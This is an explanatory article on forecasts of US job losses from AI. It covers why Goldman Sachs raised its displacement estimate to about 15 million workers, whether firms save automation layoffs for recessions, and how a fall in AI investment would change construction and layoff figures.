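A better test would compare each industry with its own past. If job growth slowed most where AI use rose most, long-standing differences such as the steady growth of health care couldn't explain it. The correlation makes it harder to argue that AI's effect on employment is limited to construction, but it doesn't by itself show how many jobs AI has eliminated.

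### Why the forecast of displaced workers rose

In August 2025, Goldman forecast that AI would displace 6–7% of US workers, with a range of 3% to 14%. Joseph Briggs raised the forecast in June 2026 to about 9%, or 15 million people over ten years. He didn't raise it because he expected more from AI, since both forecasts are based on the same 15% rise in productivity.

The old estimate used the number of people unemployed at a given time, while the new one uses the flow of workers out of their jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Someone who loses a job in March and starts another in May adds to unemployment only briefly but counts fully in the flow.

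In past data, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology raised the unemployment rate by a peak of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and the effect faded after about two years. Each 1% rise also pushed 0.5% to 0.6% of workers out of their jobs and reduced hiring by about 0.2%. Multiplying the job losses by 15 gives a range of 7.5% to 9%, so the 9% figure is the upper end. Slower hiring would reduce employment by up to another 3%.

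Fifteen million people over ten years is 125,000 a month, five times the 25,000 jobs a month that Peng's estimates imply AI was eliminating through substitution in early 2026. The two measures differ, because hers is a loss of employment and his includes people who quickly find other work, but his forecast still requires far more disruption than there has been so far.

Briggs still doesn't expect mass unemployment. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in June, he said that creating new jobs 5% faster would be enough to absorb everyone displaced. That would mean about 1.5 million extra jobs a year. If the losses are spread out, he expects AI to raise unemployment by less than one percentage point in any year.

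Neil Thompson, an MIT economist on the same podcast, thinks companies will adopt AI much more slowly than it improves, because a system also needs the right information and has to cost less than the workers. A medical office, for example, can't automate much without giving the system access to private records. Daron Acemoglu, another MIT economist on the podcast, expects net job losses of less than 2% to 4% in the next five years, but he doesn't share Briggs's confidence about what happens after that. He argued that no economic law makes job creation keep up with job destruction, and that for American workers without college degrees it has often fallen short since the late 1970s.

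The largest uncertainty is whether older technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will displace workers. AI can do a wider range of tasks than earlier office software, and Soto and colleagues report that the length of software tasks it can complete has been doubling every several months. Both could make displacement faster than Briggs's historical averages.

### Whether companies save automation layoffs for recessions

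Briggs's reassurance about unemployment depends on job losses being spread out over time, but his own research suggests they won't be. If half of the 15 million people lost their jobs during a two-year recession, 3.75 million people a year, or more than 2% of the workforce, would be losing their jobs when few employers were hiring.

Part of Briggs's evidence is the loss of routine jobs in past recessions. The share of Americans in such jobs didn't return to its earlier level after the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 or 2020, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Briggs also found that in individual industries, a 1% productivity gain from technology raised unemployment by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points if the national unemployment rate was already rising.

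His colleagues David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei had made the same argument a year earlier, in a note on "jobless growth" covered by Fortune (2025). They pointed to the recovery after the 2001 recession, when output rebounded before employment did, and productivity kept growing quickly. A common explanation is that companies use recessions to reorganize and lay off workers in their less productive areas. An insurer with a backlog of claims might keep clerks whose work AI could do, because it can't risk falling further behind. Once business slows, it can lay them off and try the AI with less risk.

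The chart of routine jobs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It covers only four downturns, and a pandemic caused one of them. Machine operators lose jobs in any recession because people buy fewer goods, and some of their jobs never came back because production had moved abroad. The industry results account for these problems better, but they show a smaller effect. An extra 0.1 to 0.2 points on top of 0.3 to 0.4 makes the damage perhaps a quarter to two-thirds worse, which is serious but doesn't mean companies save nearly all automation for recessions.

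Others doubt that a large wave of layoffs is coming. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects jobs to survive, with workers spending less time on the core task and more on checking and supervision. The political writer Richard Hanania listed eight reasons why managers keep people whose work AI could do, including wanting someone to share the blame and not wanting to feel bad about firing them. These reasons would matter less in a recession, when owners press managers to cut costs, so they may help explain why companies delay layoffs. Narayanan's argument is a stronger objection, because a company that needs people to check AI's work would still need them in a recession.

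The current low number of layoffs is consistent with both views. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, which Goldman called the lowest level in the history of the series. Goldman forecasts 2.4% GDP growth for 2027 and no recession, and expects displacement to have a larger effect only in later years, so its explanation for the low number of layoffs may go untested for some time. A recession would test it by showing whether jobs exposed to AI disappear faster than similar jobs did in earlier recessions.

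### What a fall in investment would do to both numbers

AI investment could fall in the same recession. Companies are increasingly borrowing to pay for it, so higher interest rates or disappointed investors could force them to spend less. Goldman expects global AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, with its fastest growth relative to GDP in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027*, 2026).

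A pause in that growth probably wouldn't cause a recession by itself. Removing AI's 0.6 points from Goldman's 2027 forecast would still leave economic growth of 1.8%. A fall would hurt the economy more, especially if share prices also fell and people spent less, though lower imports of equipment would offset some of the damage.

Construction jobs would disappear later, as crews finished the data centers they had already started. But Goldman's 319,000 might not show the full loss, because it measures employment against the rest of construction. Suppose the exposed industries have 2.5 million jobs, 260,000 more than if they had grown in line with all construction. A recession then eliminates 5% of construction jobs overall and 10% in the exposed industries. Those industries lose 250,000 jobs, but the above-trend figure falls by only about 138,000, to 122,000, because the trend has fallen too.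 If home builders cut jobs even more deeply, the figure could rise while data center contractors were laying people off.

The layoff count is a running total, so it can't fall, but it could miss many job losses connected to AI. An employer in a recession can truthfully blame weak sales for cutting workers whose tasks AI has taken over. An electrician who loses her job because a technology company canceled a data center probably wouldn't be counted either, since her employer would blame a lack of work. Layoffs made to pay for AI should become rarer once companies spend less on it.

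A recession could reduce construction employment while speeding up the replacement of office workers. Companies would still have the data centers they had already built, and if demand for computing fell, they might lower their prices to keep the machines busy. That would make it cheaper for other businesses to automate just as they were looking for savings.
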